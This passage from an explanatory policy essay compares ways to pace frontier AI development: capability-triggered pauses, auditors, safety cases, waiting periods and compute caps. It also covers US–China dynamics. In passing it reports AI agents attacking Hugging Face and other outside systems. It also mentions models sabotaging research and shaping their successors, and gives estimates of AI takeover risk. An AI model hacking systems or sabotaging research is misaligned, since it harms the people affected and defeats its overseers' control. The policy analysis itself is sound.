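3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
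5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and stop publishing related research. They could not let people download their frontier models, because they cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as "dangerous" and "similar", although the scheme depends on both definitions. Suppose one company's model fails a hacking test while a rival is training a model with half as much computing power but better data. The rival might be free to continue if similarity is judged by computing power, but should probably stop if it is judged by likely hacking skill.

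The scheme could be anything from a custom to a law:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor's checks | The auditor |
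| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pausing eventually, but found the mutual auditor especially promising in the meantime. It would apply the same tests to every developer, and they wouldn't have to negotiate pauses with each other. Avoiding those negotiations matters because competition law in both the EU and the United States restricts agreements between rivals, and American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. An auditor who tells each company about a failed test, without sharing anyone's plans, might avoid the problem. Alaga and Schuett say they aren't experts in competition law, so a company would need a legal opinion first.

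Contracts are also weak because courts often can't force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could keep training and pay the penalty. If the penalty were $1 billion and the developer expected to earn $5 billion by finishing first, paying would be more profitable. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

They also repeat advice that fits badly with dated targets: developers should plan other uses for their computers during a pause and avoid promising release dates. A company that has promised a model by March has a strong reason to dispute a test that the model fails in February.

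### From the June call to the November essay

Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down came in June 2026, and the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the letter gives no specific evidence for its claims and could support many different policies.

Anthropic's chief executive was more specific in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei compared them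 to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

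On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
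- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though it says laws may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start".

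None of the accord's four layers requires a company to slow down at any level of capability, so it is not an agreement to coordinate by milestone. It could still support such an agreement, since a shared trigger needs outside auditors. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. The board committee is therefore the last safeguard. Basu relays a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor's warning could also be dismissed if it went only to the company's own board.

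In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

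### Why agree on a trigger instead of a date?

People who disagree about when AI will automate its own research can still agree on what to do if it happens. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds might let people with such different timelines compromise.

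Suppose a six-month pause would cost each of two companies $10 billion. The first company's leaders think there is an 80% chance that AI will run research projects unsupervised by 2030, and the second company's leaders think there is a 10% chance. If the companies agree to pause on a fixed date, each expects to lose $10 billion. If they agree to pause only if AI reaches that capability by 2030, the first expects to lose $8 billion and the second $1 billion. The sceptical company expects to give up little by agreeing, and the worried company still gets a pause if the capability it fears arrives by then.

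The low expected cost also makes the promise less reliable. If the capability does arrive, the sceptical company faces a cost ten times what it expected, and it will look hard for reasons the test was wrong. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause just as it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, though it gave other reasons. A company could make the promise more credible by paying some of the cost early, for example by depositing money it loses if it doesn't pause.

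A shared signal can also reduce the fear of stopping alone. If one company's model fails a test, its rivals' similar models may well have the same dangerous capability, and an auditor who notifies everyone at once gives no company a head start. This resembles the race models in which a firm is willing to stop because it can see that its rival has stopped. But the signal only marks when companies are supposed to stop. They would still need a way to see that the others had stopped, which Amodei wants embedded evaluators to provide.

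Companies would still have plenty of work for their staff and chips during a pause. IFP wants companies that exceed a threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications and making further automation safer. It argues that under such a policy, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

### Gaming the test, stopping short and braking too late

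Once a test decides whether a company may continue, the company has a reason to train its models to pass. To make cheating harder, Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, partly secret methods and long tests that involve people at several stages. The auditor should also check that the company releases the same model it submitted. In 2023 the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was not the one outsiders had examined. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two models, although developers often keep updating a model after release.

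Companies might also want a rival's model to fail its tests. A company that has fallen behind could use the resulting pause to catch up, and the leader could use it to hold its competitors back. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing to address this, but that conflicts with keeping the methods secret. An independent auditor could probably resolve the conflict by examining the methods privately, but companies would then have to trust the auditor's judgement on decisions worth billions of dollars.

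It might be easier to agree that a milestone has arrived if it were defined by a choice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter, defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. That is much clearer than "human-level programming". But nobody expects a company to actually make that choice, and executives who wanted to avoid a pause could say they would keep the engineers.

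A developer may also stop just short of the line. If the line includes a good safety margin, this is what the agreement was meant to achieve. But the developer can keep improving its algorithms on smaller models, then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ends. If developers stopped only their largest training runs for a year, the first large run afterwards could be a 9-fold scale-up, going by Anthropic's figures for a normal year. This is an upper estimate, because some algorithms are hard to improve without large runs. Researchers would have missed the chance to study intermediate models, where they might have seen what was going wrong. Alaga and Schuett recommend slowing capabilities research itself to avoid this kind of jump.

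Even an honest company may stop too late. Suppose testers need two months to confirm that a model has reached the threshold, and companies need another month to wind down their research. During that time, AI would advance past the threshold by three months' worth of normal progress at the normal pace, six months' worth at double that pace, and 15 months' worth at five times that pace. Negotiators can set the threshold earlier, but a margin of six months' normal progress would be only just enough at double pace.

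If developers pause at an earlier milestone, the AI involved will look less dangerous, so more people will call the pause a false alarm and may ignore the next warning. The AI Futures Project recommends pacing aggressively by the time an Automated Coder arrives, but it warns against simply waiting for that milestone, because governments may change their minds, or people may agree that it has arrived only after AI has passed more dangerous milestones. The group therefore wants companies to start pacing moderately immediately.

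### The argument against pacing by safety cases

Amodei's risk assessments resemble a more flexible kind of trigger. Regulators could require a safety case for each new model instead of naming one capability in advance. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, describes a popular version. Before releasing a model, its developer must make a persuasive case that the model is safe and will stay under human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns.

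Westover first supposes that a "magic box" could say with certainty whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. He argues that blocking only those deployments would still be a poor way to pace AI, for several reasons:

- Spies could steal a company's algorithms or an unreleased model, and someone else could deploy it.
- Waiting until the danger is close is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.
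- A promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now proves it is serious. A pause that begins without warning would also leave little time to negotiate with other countries.
- Companies would have a reason not to release models or give them tests on which they might misbehave. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

Nobody has such a box. Westover argues that people don't know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve models. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, so companies would continue much as before but with a "stamp of approval".

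He adds two smaller objections. Vague standards would let regulators favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. A strict process could also delay AI for too long, which would postpone its benefits and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. The worry about delay is compatible with the claim that auditors would approve too much, because an unreliable process could make both kinds of error.

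The AI Futures Project's own figures from the summer show how much would depend on the auditors. In the example that Gan's race model borrowed, 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on risk assessments lowers that to around 40%, which the group translates into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, assuming three frontier companies. At that limit, the combined risk over 18 months is about 42%. If the auditors mistook a 3% monthly risk at each company for 1%, the combined risk would be about 81%. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so it is hard to see how an auditor could reliably tell 1% from 3%.

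A monthly limit also allows more total risk if companies slow down. Over 30 months, the same 1% limit would allow a combined risk of about 60%. Regulators who wanted companies to take their time would have to limit the total risk instead, or lower the monthly limit as development took longer.

Yet in its summer post, the group said its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. An ordinary slowdown treats careful and reckless companies alike, whereas a risk limit rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that it catches sabotaging research. Westover doesn't dispute that risk assessment matters, but he thinks the science is immature and that people shouldn't wait for better assessments before slowing down, because existing security failures and the Hugging Face attack already justify it.

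His strongest point is that auditors have no established way to judge a safety case for a very capable model. The objection about theft applies less well to Amodei's version, which would require companies to assess security risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) supports those assessments. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. He expects its decisions to be contested, but thinks this is better than leaving the decision to the companies. The dispute is therefore mainly over whether safety cases should set the pace by themselves.

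### Waiting periods and compute caps

As a stopgap, Westover suggests restrictions that take effect on a fixed date, whatever AI can do by then, so nobody has to trigger them. A government could make companies wait six months before using a new model for AI R&D. It could also impose a *compute cap*, which limits how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several such measures would delay AI:

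| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 14-day waiting period | Stays in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
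| 15% compute cap | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

The first three estimates come from Lifland and are medians of wide distributions. The last is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), and they say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. All four depend on the group's view of how strongly AI speeds up its own development. The group's model badly underestimated that speed-up in 2026, so the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the delays.

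In these estimates, each day of waiting delays a Superhuman AI Researcher by up to a day and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by nearly two days. This makes sense if each new model starts its research late and each delay carries over to the next model. The more of the research AI does, the more a company loses by using an older model.

A waiting period therefore has the main advantage of a shared trigger without needing an agreed milestone. The wait slows companies a great deal only if AI is driving rapid research progress, so someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself can accept the rule, expecting it to have little effect. The AI Futures Project lists two other benefits. The public would probably get new models before companies used them to build better ones, and a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage research or shape its successor.

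The rule still needs definitions. Amodei's version applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better on some agreed measure, a company could produce three models in a row, each 5% better than the last, and use each one immediately, even though the third would be about 16% better than the original model. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait. Lifland's estimates assume that every small improvement has to wait, an assumption he calls generous, so a law with a loophole would achieve less than he estimates.

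Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI R&D. They could probably recognise most cases by reviewing what the model did. Safety research is a harder case. Exempting it might also let through capabilities work, but without an exemption, safety researchers would have to use older models than the ones they are trying to make safe.

Compute caps restrict something easier to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspecting computing power is technically feasible and that few companies have much of it. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In an invented example, a company reduces the share of its computing spent on capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% and increases the share spent on serving customers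 from 19% to 51%.

The weak point is classifying research as safety or capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely, and much safety research also makes models more useful. In its summer post, the AI Futures Project suggested making companies publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies might respond by keeping their best models and methods out of safety research, which would make the research less relevant.

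A percentage cap also allows more computing as a company grows. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's computing leaves that research with a little under a quarter of its original amount. If the company's total computing then tripled every year, capabilities research would be back to its original amount in about 16 months, which is broadly consistent with a delay of around a year. Westover's stricter suggestion, a limit equal to 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, would not grow with the company.

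The two measures also add time at different stages. A cap that stays at a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project thinks the extra time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. A waiting period has more effect later, but the group estimates that a 60–90 day wait delays a Superhuman AI Researcher by only about two months. If AI automates its own research in 2027, as the group expects, the wait alone would barely change the year in which that happens.

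### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period for each new frontier model. He also said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

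Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Lifland still considers the 14 days worthwhile, partly as practice. Anthropic will have to decide what counts as a new model and what counts as capabilities research, and other companies could learn from its answers if it published them.

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The estimate also leaves out the stated purpose of the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the delay could be valuable even if it didn't postpone the next dangerous capability at all. Outsiders will be able to judge this better if Anthropic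 reports what it fixed.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. This is mildly encouraging for voluntary pauses, because Alaga and Schuett had worried that investors would punish companies that agreed to stop. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay so long that it makes the company lose customers.

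### Is slowing down justified, and who should decide?

IFP accepts that companies are making rapid progress towards automating AI R&D, but thinks it is much less clear how far this will accelerate AI or how dangerous it will be. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities. METR's October assessment of Anthropic does suggest a speed-up, but it covers only one company and gives a wide range. If good ideas become harder to find, even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Slowing down could also delay new medicines and economic growth.

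IFP therefore wants governments to prepare for pacing before deciding whether to use it. It recommends 23 measures that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. These include research on ways to verify what AI companies are doing and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. IFP also warns that a government with no plan might respond to a crisis with a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

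This approach makes sense if there is time to prepare. IFP itself asks how long policymakers have if progress stays exponential, but it has no answer. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a year spent only on preparation could use up all the time available. But preparing doesn't rule out slowing down. Auditors could start checking how companies use their computing power before anyone agreed on a cap, and those checks would also show whether IFP's doubts about acceleration were justified.

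Critics also disagree about who should have the power to slow AI down. If companies decide together, they might protect their profits as well as the public, and people outside the industry would have no say. Alaga and Schuett argue that if AI seriously threatens public safety, democratic institutions need to be involved. But under government control, an official who dislikes one company could find fault with its safety case, and nobody could easily prove bias. The AI Futures Project considers compute limits safer in this respect because the same limit applies to every company.

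The accord leaves most of these decisions with boards and auditors that the companies choose. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would be more independent if a government licensed it, limited how much any one company could pay it and published the reasons for its decisions. The government could also set the threshold by law in advance and leave the auditor to judge only whether a model had reached it, which would give officials less opportunity to single out one company.

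### China and the length of the American lead

An agreement among American companies does not bind anyone in China. Amodei gives this as one of his main reasons for rejecting a complete stop, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett considered the worry overblown because they expected pauses to be short, thought export controls would limit China's access to advanced chips, and believed that fear of their government gave Chinese companies less reason to build frontier language models. The last reason looks weaker now that Chinese companies compete only months behind the American frontier.

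The AI Futures Project puts China roughly four to eight months behind in capability. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely, because a halt would also slow Chinese developers, who rely on American algorithms and train their models on the output of American ones. A 60–90 day waiting period would use up only part of the lead. A compute cap that delayed American companies by a year could use up nearly all of it, although the companies would still make progress in the meantime.

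If Chinese spies can steal a new American model soon after it is built, racing ahead does little to preserve the lead. American companies might end up further ahead if they slowed down and spent the time on security. The benefit would depend on how quickly they could protect themselves against a determined state. Hobbhahn's plan allowed several years for some of the necessary protections.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without really arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Measures within the United States could provide much of the time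 needed if Amodei is right, but they would only provide time to negotiate with China if Lifland is.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard for an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. They would also try to slow China down, which Westover says would include sabotage. These efforts could make a later agreement much harder to reach and might provoke retaliation against American data centres.

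An international trigger would also need better verification than a domestic one. Inspectors at an American company can interview staff and read its records, and the company risks prosecution if it lies. But a government could hide chips in a secret data centre and control everyone who worked there. The AI Futures Project therefore wants countries to develop ways of checking the hardware, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips, before they need to rely on an agreement. This work could begin now, even if people can't yet agree on the trigger.
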